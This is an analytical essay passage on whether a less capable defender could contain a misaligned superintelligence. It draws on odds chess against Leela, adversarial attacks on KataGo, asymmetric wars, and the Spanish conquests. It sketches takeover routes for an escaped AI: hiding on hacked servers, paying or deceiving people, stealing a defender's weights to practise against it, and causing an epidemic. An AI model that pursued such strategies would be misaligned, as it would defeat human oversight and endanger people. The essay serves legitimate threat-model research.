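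Even grandmasters with extra pieces can lose to engines. titotal mentions a grandmaster who, with an extra knight, won 80% of games against the engine Komodo. But by 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, had lost 14–2 to the engine Leela despite having an extra knight. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura then lost 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook and drew a match of even faster games with an extra queen. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela played without a rook and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

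In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat its engine, Leela, over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela played without a queen, and its opponent played without a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14. Humans needed more than 70 moves on average to win a game.

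However, the participants found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela usually let positions repeat when it was far behind. Draws didn't help them win the prize, but they would have been enough for a player who only wanted to survive. A forum user named Pablo Restrepo played for draws against Leela when it started without a rook. In the discussion under Kaufman's post, he shows games in which he blocked the position and moved his king between two squares, in one case until move 125. He won none of his 14 games but drew five. Nakamura, a vastly better player, won two and drew five. In these very small samples, Restrepo survived 36% of his games and Nakamura 50%, a much smaller gap than Restrepo could have achieved by playing to win.

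### Jerusalem, November 2025

Most of these games were fast, which favours computers. The best test at normal speed took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and the organisers paid prize money for wins and draws so they would play seriously. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

Leela started 31 games without one of its rooks, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, the level of a strong tournament player, and Leela performed as well as a 2321-rated player would with all the pieces. The humans scored 29%, counting each draw as half a win, but avoided defeat in 42% of games.

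Leela performed better against stronger opponents, reaching 2417 against those with titles. Leela Chess Zero explains that the program assumes its opponent is good enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players benefit from this mistaken assumption because they accept the draw, whereas stronger players play on and sometimes lose.

From these results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela at this speed with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. The second estimate is less certain, because Leela played only two games without a knight and won both. The human players' ratings may also be too low, since many were teenagers who were probably still improving. If Leela's rating with all its pieces is about 3550, similar to titotal's figure for Stockfish 14, the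 rook makes up for a gap of roughly 1,150 points and the knight for about 950.

In all five wins against Leela, the player's accuracy was at least 97% on Lichess's scale, which measures how close a player's moves are to Stockfish's choices. Some players lost with 90–92%, and some drew with up to 94%. This is only weak evidence that a defender with a large advantage must play almost perfectly, because five wins is a small sample and some of the winners' accuracy may have been a result of winning. Good moves are easier to find in a simple winning position than in a messy one.

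Humans did much better against Leela when they had more time to think. Playing without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 in blitz against the top-50 grandmasters, but 2321 in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project therefore estimates that the longer time limit was worth about 600 points to the humans. In a 60-move game, each human had about two hours in Jerusalem, compared with five minutes in blitz. That is 24 times as long, so each doubling of time was worth nearly 130 points. This figure is only rough, because the two groups of players were very different.

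rebel13.nl's experiments give similar numbers for weak engines and much smaller ones for strong engines. Each doubling of time was worth 112 to 124 points to Fruit, but only 15 to 38 to Stockfish 14. If strength is thinking time, the ratio form then gives a decisiveness of about 1 for Fruit and between 0.1 and 0.3 for Stockfish 14. In chess at least, a weaker player seems to benefit more from extra thinking than a very strong one. A defender that has months to prepare against an attack it can foresee may be in the position of the players in Jerusalem. If it has to respond within minutes, it is playing blitz.

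### A million online games

Leela's odds bots had played more than a million games on Lichess by December 2025, a far larger sample than the 31 games in Jerusalem, but the players weren't chosen at random. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning consistently stop or switch to a smaller advantage, whereas people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Leela moves quickly, and people tend to copy its pace and play worse than usual. They may also resign too early, because the games don't affect their ratings and they can always get a rematch. One user played more than a thousand games and visibly distorted one of the graphs. The author guesses that all this inflates Leela's apparent strength by a couple of hundred points.

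People can also learn to beat Leela when it plays with a handicap. One commenter, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess, faced Leela without its bishops and knights. The commenter lost or drew nine games before winning, helped by advice remembered from chess books. titotal needed about fifty games to win with an extra rook. A defender could learn in the same way only if its early defeats weren't fatal.

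The bots may also improve. They could search for longer, or use an opponent's past games to predict that person's mistakes. So the break-even ratings are estimates for 2025 programs and could easily rise.

### Why extra pieces help strong players more

An extra knight is worth less to a bad player than to a good one. In a passage that titotal quotes, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who hosts the Leela bots on his home computers, estimates how large a rating gap a knight can make up for:

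| Player with the extra knight | Rating gap that a knight makes up for |
|---|---|
| International Master | About 1,000 |
| 1800 | About 600 |
| 1400 | About 400 |
| 1100 | About 300 |
| 900 | About 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | About 50 |

Weak players often lose pieces by accident, so an extra piece at the start helps them little. Using an advantage also takes skill, such as knowing which exchanges to make. When titotal was a child, their father could beat them even when he played without a queen.

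Resources can therefore replace skill only once the weaker side is competent enough to keep and use them. The ratio-form formula for tolerable lag doesn't account for this, because it gives a resource advantage the same value however skilled the defender is. If AI conflict is more like chess, a defender far behind would have less skill and would also get less value from its resources. A thousand data centres would help a defender that could secure them, but a less capable one might lose them to the attacker.

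At least in chess, Kaufman disagrees that an AI defender would be safer than a human because it wouldn't fall for tricks. He says that Leela's odds bots also do far better than ordinary engines do against programs trained on human games, and that giving odds to such a program is much like giving them to a human of equal strength. Against traditional engines, he thinks the odds bots' advantage is probably smaller but still clear, since avoiding exchanges when behind is good strategy against any opponent.

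### Go

In Go, the weaker player can start with up to nine extra stones on the board. Among amateurs, each stone makes up for a gap of roughly one rank. Two or three stones are a large advantage for a top professional, but they don't guarantee a win against a computer. In January 2018 a program called Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then one of the strongest players in the world, even though he started with two extra stones. Go players usually add half a point to one side's score to prevent ties, so a weaker player can't hold out for a draw the way they can in chess.

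A weaker player can still win by exploiting a stronger opponent's blind spot. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go engine, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs could beat the program. In its most reliable attack, it gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring that KataGo has made. KataGo does not detect the threat to the ring until it is too late to save it.

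Amateurs beat the attacking program, which beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. Ratings can't represent a cycle like this. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, used the same method to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked Go program without a computer's help during play.

Attempts to repair the weakness had limited success. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already trained it on positions that showed the attack, but a newly trained attacker beat the improved version 91% of the time. Tseng and colleagues then trained a defender against successive attackers for nine rounds, and a new attacker still won 81% of games. They also built an engine on a different type of neural network, which lost 78% of its games to another attacker. The defences stopped some known attacks, but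 most of the new attacks that succeeded were variations on the original one.

This could help an aligned defender, since a misaligned superintelligence might have blind spots that a much weaker system could find. But the attacking program needed a copy of KataGo to practise against, and KataGo didn't change while it trained. People might have a copy of a misaligned AI from before it escaped, but they probably wouldn't have an up-to-date one if the AI had since spent six months improving itself in hiding. Meanwhile, the misaligned AI could practise against the defender if it stole the defender's weights, or if the public could use the defender freely. If the defence were made up of a million copies of one system, they would all share the same blind spots. Exploits of this kind seem more likely to favour the attacker, because a defence against them is only as strong as its weakest point.

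### From the board to a real conflict

titotal wrote the essay partly to answer Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in discussing details because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that people would start with an enormous resource advantage if they discovered a misaligned AI early. The world's armed forces could unite against an AI that still needed humans for its electricity and servers. titotal adds that a less intelligent AI that cooperates with people might also beat a much more intelligent one.

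titotal also accepts that real conflicts contain secrets, new technology, betrayal and far more possible strategies than chess, and that all of these favour the more intelligent side. The extra queen gave titotal 30% more material, but human generals have won battles against much worse odds than that. So the experiment can't tell us how large a resource advantage people would need.

Some readers thought titotal had assumed away the hard part. One replied that detecting the AI is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a superintelligence wouldn't let people know there was a fight until it was sure to win. Another argued that an AI that has absorbed most of the world's information has a huge resource advantage of its own and is much faster than people. A reader also pointed out that designers of strategy games often give computer opponents extra resources at high difficulty, but skilled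 humans still reliably beat them.

The objection about detection is serious because a chess player knows that the game has begun, who the opponent is and what the opponent is trying to do. The player can also see every piece, and neither side can make new ones except by promoting a pawn. People facing a hidden AI might have none of these advantages. Chess players also take turns, so Leela could not use its speed to make ten moves in a row. An attacker outside chess could do that, and could use the first few moves to remove the defender's extra pieces.

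Some differences favour the defender, though. Leela could lose a game without serious consequences, whereas a misaligned AI that failed once might be found and shut down. The volunteers who built Leela's odds bots could train them on huge numbers of games against imitation humans. A misaligned AI could run simulations of a takeover, but it would have little chance to test them against the real world without revealing itself. People can also change the rules before the contest, for example by restricting who can order DNA.

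titotal's main claim survives the later results. With enough extra material, a much weaker player can beat a stronger one, and Miles was wrong if he meant that no advantage in resources could ever be enough. But the estimate of how much is enough has not survived. An extra queen was plenty for an amateur against the best ordinary engine, and nowhere near enough against one that volunteers had trained for the task. People who test their defences against AIs that have never practised fighting with few resources could make the same mistake. A misaligned AI that had just escaped would start with few resources, so it would have every reason to practise.

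## Wars won by the weaker side

Wars have features that chess lacks, such as hiding places, new weapons and voters who want the fighting to stop. Weak states and rebels also have a long record of beating much stronger enemies. North Vietnam outlasted the United States, and Afghan guerrillas outlasted the Soviet Union, so perhaps a weaker defender AI could outlast a misaligned superintelligence. Whether this follows depends on what the weaker sides lacked and why the stronger sides gave up.

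### Two centuries of unequal wars

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) counted how often the weaker side wins. He measured each side's material power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere. He called a war asymmetric if the stronger side's figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965, for example, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. After halving the US figure, the ratio is about 50 to 1.

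Multiplying the population ratio by the troop ratio makes the gap between two sides sound larger than it is. The United States had about ten times as many people as North Vietnam and about ten times as many troops, which multiplies to a gap of about a hundredfold. A state with only 3.2 times as many people and troops as its enemy would just reach the tenfold threshold.

Weaker sides won nearly 30% of the asymmetric wars between 1800 and 1998. Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, extends the data to 2003 and puts the figure at 28.5% of 200 wars. It also shows a steep rise over time:

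| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

The list of cases in the 2001 article gives almost the same result for the last period. Of the 44 wars on the list that began in 1950 or later and have a recorded outcome, the stronger side failed to win 23, or 52%.

Before halving, every strong side in these wars had at least ten times its enemy's material power, yet the weaker sides won 28.5% of the time. If the ratio form of the contest success function applies to these wars, their decisiveness can't be higher than about 0.4, which means that the numbers of people and soldiers only weakly determine who wins.

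The 28.5% figure probably overstates the chances of a typical weak state. Governments that expect an enemy to crush them often submit without a fight, and those cases are not in the data.

### What the figures count

Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so the wars "won by the weaker side" include stalemates like Korea. This definition suits a defender whose aim is to survive.

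Victory is hard to define. Cianciara's *How the Strong Lose Wars* (2012) mentions a scholar who distinguished fifteen ways of judging it. Cianciara himself asks whether the stronger side achieved the aims it went to war for, but even then he was unsure how to classify the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The measure of power is also crude, as Arreguín-Toft admits. He thinks national income might be the most useful single measure, but nobody recorded it before the 1920s. He treats technology as a multiplier of power and leaves it out of the ratio, along with skill, training and organisation.

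As a result, the list counts the Second Opium War (1856–60), the war between China and Japan in 1894–95, and the Six-Day War of 1967 as defeats for the stronger side. Britain and France won the first, Japan the second and Israel the third, so the list must treat China as the stronger side in the first two and the Arab states as the stronger side in the third. In each war, a large but less effective power lost to a smaller and more effective one. Anyone who cites the 28.5% as evidence that less capable sides can win is therefore counting some wars that the more capable side won.

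### Why strong sides lose

The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that strong states lose wars to weaker opponents because they care less about the outcome. Only the weaker side is fighting for its survival. As the war drags on, voters in a democracy, or rival members of the elite in a dictatorship, tire of it and force their leaders to withdraw.

Arreguín-Toft objects to Mack's theory that strong states often care a great deal. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in southern Africa because it believed its empire depended on India and the sea route to India depended on the Cape. The theory also doesn't explain why some unequal wars end quickly or why weaker sides have won more often over time. Cianciara adds that Georgia had its sovereignty at stake in 2008 and still lost to Russia within days.

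Arreguín-Toft himself explains these wins by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, and an indirect one aims to destroy its will. A weak side can defend itself directly, with a regular army, or indirectly, with guerrillas who avoid battle and wear the enemy down. A strong side can attack the enemy's forces directly, or attack indirectly through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, usually by harming civilians. If both sides use the same approach, the weaker side has no way to offset the stronger side's power and usually loses quickly. If they use opposite approaches, the war drags on and the stronger side may give up.

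The book's figures, as Adrien Schu reproduces them in a review for the French Ministry of Defence, fit this fairly well. The weaker side won 23% of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach and 64% of the 22 in which they used opposite approaches. The wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

But 64% of 22 is only 14 wars. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and recoding three wars would lower the figure to 50%. The coding is also debatable. A note in the 2001 article describes Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches, but the article's list of cases records both sides as using the same approach.

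The theory explains less well why weaker sides have won more often over time. Arreguín-Toft argues that after 1945 rebels around the world copied Mao's guerrilla methods while the great powers trained for tank battles. The share of wars fought with opposite approaches did rise, from 6% in the early nineteenth century to 22% after 1950. If weaker sides had always won 23% of same-approach wars and 64% of the others, this change would have raised their share of victories by about 7 percentage points, but it rose by 39. Schu points out that weaker sides also came to win more of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, from 7% in 1800–1849 to 32% in 1950–2003, so something other than a difference in approach must have helped them.

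He also finds that the book's two main case studies fit its theory badly. Arreguín-Toft accepts that the United States had beaten the Vietnamese communists militarily by 1969, but it withdrew anyway. In Afghanistan, the Soviet Union turned to barbarism against guerrillas. Under the theory, it should have won the war, but it withdrew too. Mack's explanation seems to fit both cases at least as well.

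In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies and argued that mechanisation makes modern armies worse at defeating insurgents. They argued that mechanised forces have too little contact with local people to learn who the insurgents are, and so find it hard to punish or reward the right people. Nineteenth-century armies depended less on vehicles and mixed more with the population.

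Cianciara thinks strong states fail because of their goals. A state that tries to remake another country's political or economic system needs years of cooperation from people who may hate it. NATO avoided this problem in 1999, when it forced Yugoslav troops out of Kosovo without overthrowing the Yugoslav government. However, after excluding civil wars, his sample contained only seven asymmetric wars that began between 1990 and 2008.

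### Why a superintelligence might not give up

These theories give different reasons why strong sides lose, but most depend on a weakness that a misaligned superintelligence might not have. It has no voters, and it would probably be much better than an army at identifying who was resisting it. If its goal were only to get people out of the way, it wouldn't need to govern them. People would presumably shut it down if they won, so it might also be fighting for its own survival, in which case Mack's imbalance of resolve would disappear.

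Dictatorships also lose wars against weaker opponents, so an AI's lack of voters matters less than it might seem. In the book, Arreguín-Toft argues that his pattern holds whatever kind of government the two sides have. But a dictator's generals and rivals can demand an end to the war, and a single AI may face no such pressure unless its copies develop conflicting goals.

The enemy's mercy is harder for a defender to do without. Guerrillas can't hold ground, so they have to leave their families, farms and towns within the enemy's reach. Arreguín-Toft concludes that guerrilla warfare can become "prohibitively expensive" if the invaders show no restraint or want to destroy the population. In March 1900, after the British had captured the first Boer capital, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. Their faith in British civility was the deciding factor in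 choosing guerrilla war. The British then put civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died, and Britain won the war.

Russia's conquest of the Caucasus is a similar case. For years, Muslim fighters ambushed Russian columns and vanished into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down enough of the forest to bring up heavy artillery, and by 1859 they had destroyed the mountain strongholds.

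In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded that pushing North Vietnam to its breaking point would amount to virtual genocide. The United States was unwilling to go that far, which is much of the reason North Vietnam could outlast it. A superintelligence that was indifferent to people, or wanted them dead, would have no such limit.

The weaker sides in these wars were also at least as intelligent as their enemies. North Vietnam's leaders studied their early battles and saw that American firepower would destroy their regular units in almost any open fight. They taught their soldiers to get so close to American troops that the Americans couldn't safely call in artillery or aircraft, and they shifted more of their effort to guerrilla warfare. A defender AI could adapt like this only if it understood what the attacker was doing, and a large capability lag might prevent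 that.

North Vietnam had far fewer resources than its enemy but, as far as anyone can tell, no capability lag. Its victory is evidence that a side with equal ability can overcome a large disadvantage in resources when its enemy holds back. We can learn almost nothing from it about how large a capability lag a defender could tolerate.

### When the AI is the guerrilla

A misaligned AI that had just escaped would itself be the materially weaker side and would have good reasons to fight like a guerrilla. According to Arreguín-Toft, guerrillas need a sanctuary and a population that supports them. The AI's sanctuary could be hacked servers or servers in countries that wouldn't cooperate with the search, and it could get people's help by paying or deceiving them.

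The rise in victories by weaker sides is a bad sign for people, who would be the stronger side looking for a hidden enemy. Unplugging AI servers around the world, as the players did in the Washington exercise, would be roughly like the Russians felling the forests of Chechnya to remove the enemy's cover, except that people depend on the servers.

People would have one advantage over most strong states, because they would be fighting for their survival at home and couldn't simply withdraw when their losses grew. They could still fail through lack of interest if they never accepted the threat was real.

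### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century come closer to a contest between a small, capable attacker and a large, less capable defender. Kokotajlo (2020) uses them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that a small AI with only a modest advantage might take over the world.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. The emperor received Cortés in the city, and Cortés took him hostage. The Spaniards suffered heavy losses when the Aztecs drove them out in 1520, but Cortés returned with local allies and captured the city in 1521.

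Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He told the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him at their meeting and ruled through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had largely succeeded, although his enemies sometimes had more cannons.

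Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone can explain these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish weapons and training could have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mostly because they had more experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for over a century. The local rulers had never dealt with such invaders and misjudged what they would dare to do.

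If he is right, the lag that destroyed these empires was small. The Aztecs and Incas were no less intelligent than the Spaniards, and a few decades of experience might have closed much of the gap. The Incas did start to learn. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But by then the Spaniards held the capital, and he couldn't retake it.

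### Disease and local allies

Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and some readers, including Matthew Barnett, thought he had underrated disease. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed their emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that was dividing the empire when Pizarro arrived. Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, probably in part because Africans had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

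Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He later read three long histories of the period and withdrew the limit. Afonso had no help from plague, and even an Inca empire that had lost nine tenths of its people would have far outnumbered 168 soldiers. But a state that loses most of its people and its rulers is probably much less than a tenth as strong as before, because nobody knows whose orders to follow. Afonso's success is also less striking than the other two, since he was trying to hold ports, not whole empires.

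The disease objection is not very reassuring about a defender AI's chances. An attacker immune to biological weapons could deliberately cause an epidemic like the smallpox the Spaniards brought by accident.

The objection about allies is a stronger challenge to the idea that a tiny force defeated an empire. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés began the final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The Spaniards made up about 1% of the attacking force, and the two armies may have been about the same size. Many of the allies joined because they resented Aztec rule.

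Still, Cortés had recruited that army in two years, starting with 500 men and little knowledge of the country. Kokotajlo counts this diplomacy as part of Cortés's advantage. He suggests that an AI takeover might look less like humans fighting robots than like two groups of humans fighting each other, one of them with AI advisers that end up in control. The Spaniards later betrayed their allies and ruled them as well.

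We can't work out how often such attempts succeed from three successes. Kokotajlo denies that he picked convenient cases. He notes that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that the Indian Ocean had no counterpart where the Portuguese could have failed. That is a fair defence for the biggest targets, but to estimate the odds we would need to count every small expedition that set out to conquer a much larger society, including those that vanished.

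### Which side the defender would be on

| Case | More people and troops | Better strategy or organisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | United States | Neither side clearly | United States withdrew |
| Chechnya, 1830–59 | Russia | Neither side clearly | Russia won |
| China and Japan, 1894–95 | China | Japan | Japan won |
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Aztecs at first, nearly even by the end | Spaniards, by a modest margin | Cortés and his allies won |

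If people discovered a misaligned AI early, the defender would resemble China in 1894 or the Aztecs in 1519, with more resources and less ability than the attacker. The attacker would then count as the weaker side, and weaker sides won 28.5% of the wars in the data. The other 71.5% should not reassure the defender, because many of those victories went to European empires that had better weapons and organisation as well as greater numbers. Few of the wars were between a side with more resources and a side with more ability, and nobody has worked out the odds for those alone.

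A defender would resemble North Vietnam or the Chechens only after the attacker had taken most of the world's resources. Unlike them, it would also be less able than its attacker, which might show even less restraint than the Russians did. Lanchester's laws assume fixed armies, so they leave out how a defender could lose its advantage in resources, but the conquest of Mexico shows how quickly that can happen. The Aztecs probably had their best chance in April 1519, when Cortés had about 500 men and had not yet found any allies.

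## Whether the advantage of superior intelligence has a ceiling

The Spaniards who conquered Mexico were perhaps a few decades of experience ahead of the Aztecs. A misaligned superintelligence could be much further ahead of its defenders, and some people think that beyond a certain gap, nothing the defenders did would matter.

### The argument for an unbounded advantage

The best-known advocates of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a chapter called "We'd Lose", and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls it "a dicey affair" to try to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs. The argument, pieced together from the book's website and Yudkowsky's earlier writing, runs roughly as follows:

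1. A more intelligent agent finds more of the available options.
2. Some of those options lie outside anything the weaker side can foresee.
3. The stronger side chooses where to fight, so it can use them.
4. Therefore, beyond some gap in intelligence, no preparation by the weaker side helps.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) illustrates most of this, with humans standing for the AI and slow, trusting aliens standing for us. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker at one bit per second. The flickers encode pictures of another universe, whose inhabitants are apparently running the humans' universe as a simulation. Human physicists work out much of the aliens' physics from a handful of pictures. The humans later talk the aliens into giving them internet access, then trick one of them into mixing vials that produce tiny machines. Counted from the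 first conversation, this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from data, since one bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks humans are nowhere near that limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as one hypothesis by the third frame. A participant in the discussion of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) objects that Newton's theory is much simpler and fits the same apple. Yudkowsky allows for this, but an attacker can't do much with a theory until it has some way to distinguish that theory from its rivals.

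Speed also explains much of the humans' success in the story. They live through half a billion years while three days pass for the aliens, so they are about 60 billion times as fast. Even an attacker of average human intelligence would be extremely dangerous at that speed.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A novice playing a chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but does know that it won't reach out and tip the board over. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it uses facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if we saw it. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of asking someone from the tenth century how people a thousand years later cool their houses. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living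 room. If they saw the blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature.

For the third step, *Real is rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess without playing well, such as bribing, drugging or shooting the opponent, or switching the pieces when they aren't looking.

### Growing forever and growing enough

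"Unbounded advantage" can mean that the attacker's advantage keeps growing however far ahead it already is, or that the defender is certain to lose once the gap reaches some finite size. Either claim can be true without the other. Humans would still dominate chimpanzees if human intelligence never increased again, so a gap can be decisive even if the advantage stops growing. An attacker could also get better at mathematics forever and still be unable to beat a sensible adult at noughts and crosses.

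Suppose the chance of survival at a lag of L months is:

P = c + (1 − c) × 2^(−L/6)

Here c is the defender's chance of success that remains no matter how far ahead the attacker gets. If c is 80%, every extra month of lag lowers the defender's chance, but a defender that needs at least a 75% chance could tolerate any lag. If c is zero, the same requirement allows a lag of only two and a half months.

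Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that humanity would certainly lose to a misaligned superintelligence. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that more of it may not always bring more power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they deny that AI will stall near the human level. To refute them, critics would have to show that a superintelligence's limits are low enough to stop it from winning. A Lawfare review of their book treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as a question they don't settle.

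Even if the four steps are sound, they don't establish how far behind a defender must be to lose. The usual examples involve enormous gaps, such as a thousand years of science, the difference between humans and chimpanzees, or half a billion years of thinking. It is plausible that a defender that far behind would lose, but this doesn't show that one six months behind would.

### Games with a best answer

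In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson describe how a superintelligence could have little room to outperform humans on tasks so easy that humans already do them almost perfectly, or so hard that nobody can do them well.

Noughts and crosses is the standard example of an easy task. In any game where two players move in turn, with no chance, no hidden information and a limit on its length, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. A player who knows the right strategy gets that result against any opponent. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced a proof that draughts on an 8 × 8 board is a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and they had been running computers on the problem on and off since 1989. An ordinary computer with their results can't lose to a superintelligence from the starting position.

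That strategy was very hard to find but is easy to follow. A defender could therefore benefit from answers it could not discover itself, if someone else found them in time.

Chess seems to have a ceiling, judging by how often the best programs now draw with each other, although nobody has solved the game. Even so, chess has probably encouraged people to expect superior intelligence to bring unlimited dominance. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* describes how strongly Garry Kasparov's 1997 defeat by a computer impressed people thinking about AI.

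The ceiling also depends on the starting position. A perfect player that started without its queen would almost certainly lose to an ordinary copy of Stockfish, because Stockfish is good enough to use its advantage even against a much more intelligent opponent.

Real conflicts seldom have rules as clear as these. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to us, if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to find all the best strategies, and if what we know about how it works doesn't easily let us rule anything out. Chess as a formal game is huge, but its rules at least let us rule out a pawn moving backwards. The internet and the real world are at the rich end of the scale.

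### Limits on prediction

Weather forecasting is Heninger and Johnson's main example of a task too hard for anyone. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. After about ten days, detailed simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the time of year. In the 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz calculated that nobody could forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead (Stewart, 2026, *Intelligence isn't always the limiting factor*).

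Intelligence helps so little here because small measurement errors grow quickly. Suppose errors double every day, and a forecaster's first measurement is a thousand times as accurate as the forecast has to be. The forecast will be useful for about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. A rival whose measurements are a thousand times more accurate than the forecaster's gets about twenty days, and one whose measurements are a million times more accurate gets about thirty. In the real atmosphere the gains are even smaller, because the smallest errors grow fastest.

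Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to control people precisely over long periods.

Several readers replied that an agent doesn't have to predict a system to control it. People can build a roof without forecasting next month's weather, and a good pinball player can keep the ball within reach of the flippers without knowing where it will be in a minute. Con artists manipulate people without any model of the brain. This seems right as long as the attacker can keep watching the system and adjusting its actions. Chaos is a bigger obstacle to a plan that has to run for months without contact. One commenter suggested that a nature retreat might be enough to clear an AI's influence from someone's mind.

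Unpredictability can also help the defender directly. Suppose the defender inspects one of ten data centres each day, chosen at random. An attacker hiding in one of them has a 90% chance of avoiding inspection each day, wherever it moves, and about a 4% chance of avoiding it for a month. Greater intelligence doesn't improve these odds, provided the attacker can't learn each day's choice in time and the inspectors would recognise the attacker if they saw it.

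### The speed of experiments

The online simulator *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* presents five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve, as identified by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody has yet, some systems are inherently complex, people may resist or insist on being involved, and the laws of physics apply to everyone.

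The time experiments take can put a ceiling on how fast an AI develops technology, even if there is no ceiling on how fast it thinks. A human team might need ten years to develop a weapon, with eight years spent thinking and two spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast would need 2.8 years, and one that thinks a thousand times as fast would still need slightly over two.

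But a cleverer attacker could shorten those two years by choosing better experiments and running more of them at once. It could also reanalyse other people's results, as the humans in *That Alien Message* do when they learn more from the aliens' physics papers than the aliens had. How much time this would save depends on the technology. Simulation might replace most tests of a new computer chip, but it is less likely to replace growing a virus in living animals.

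### Encryption

Solved games such as draughts show that extra intelligence can become useless, but a defender can't limit an attacker to playing one. Encryption is more useful in practice. It scrambles a message with a secret key, usually a long string of bits, and anyone without the key has to guess it or find a shortcut. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys but adds very little work for people who already have the key.

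A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about five trillion years on average to find the right one. An attacker a million times faster would need about five million years. The defender could cancel that improvement by adding 20 bits to the key, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

If the attacker's computing power doubles every four months, going from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key offsets 128 doublings, or nearly 43 years of lag. With AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, the longer key takes roughly 40% more work to use, and few other defences offset so much lag with so little extra work.

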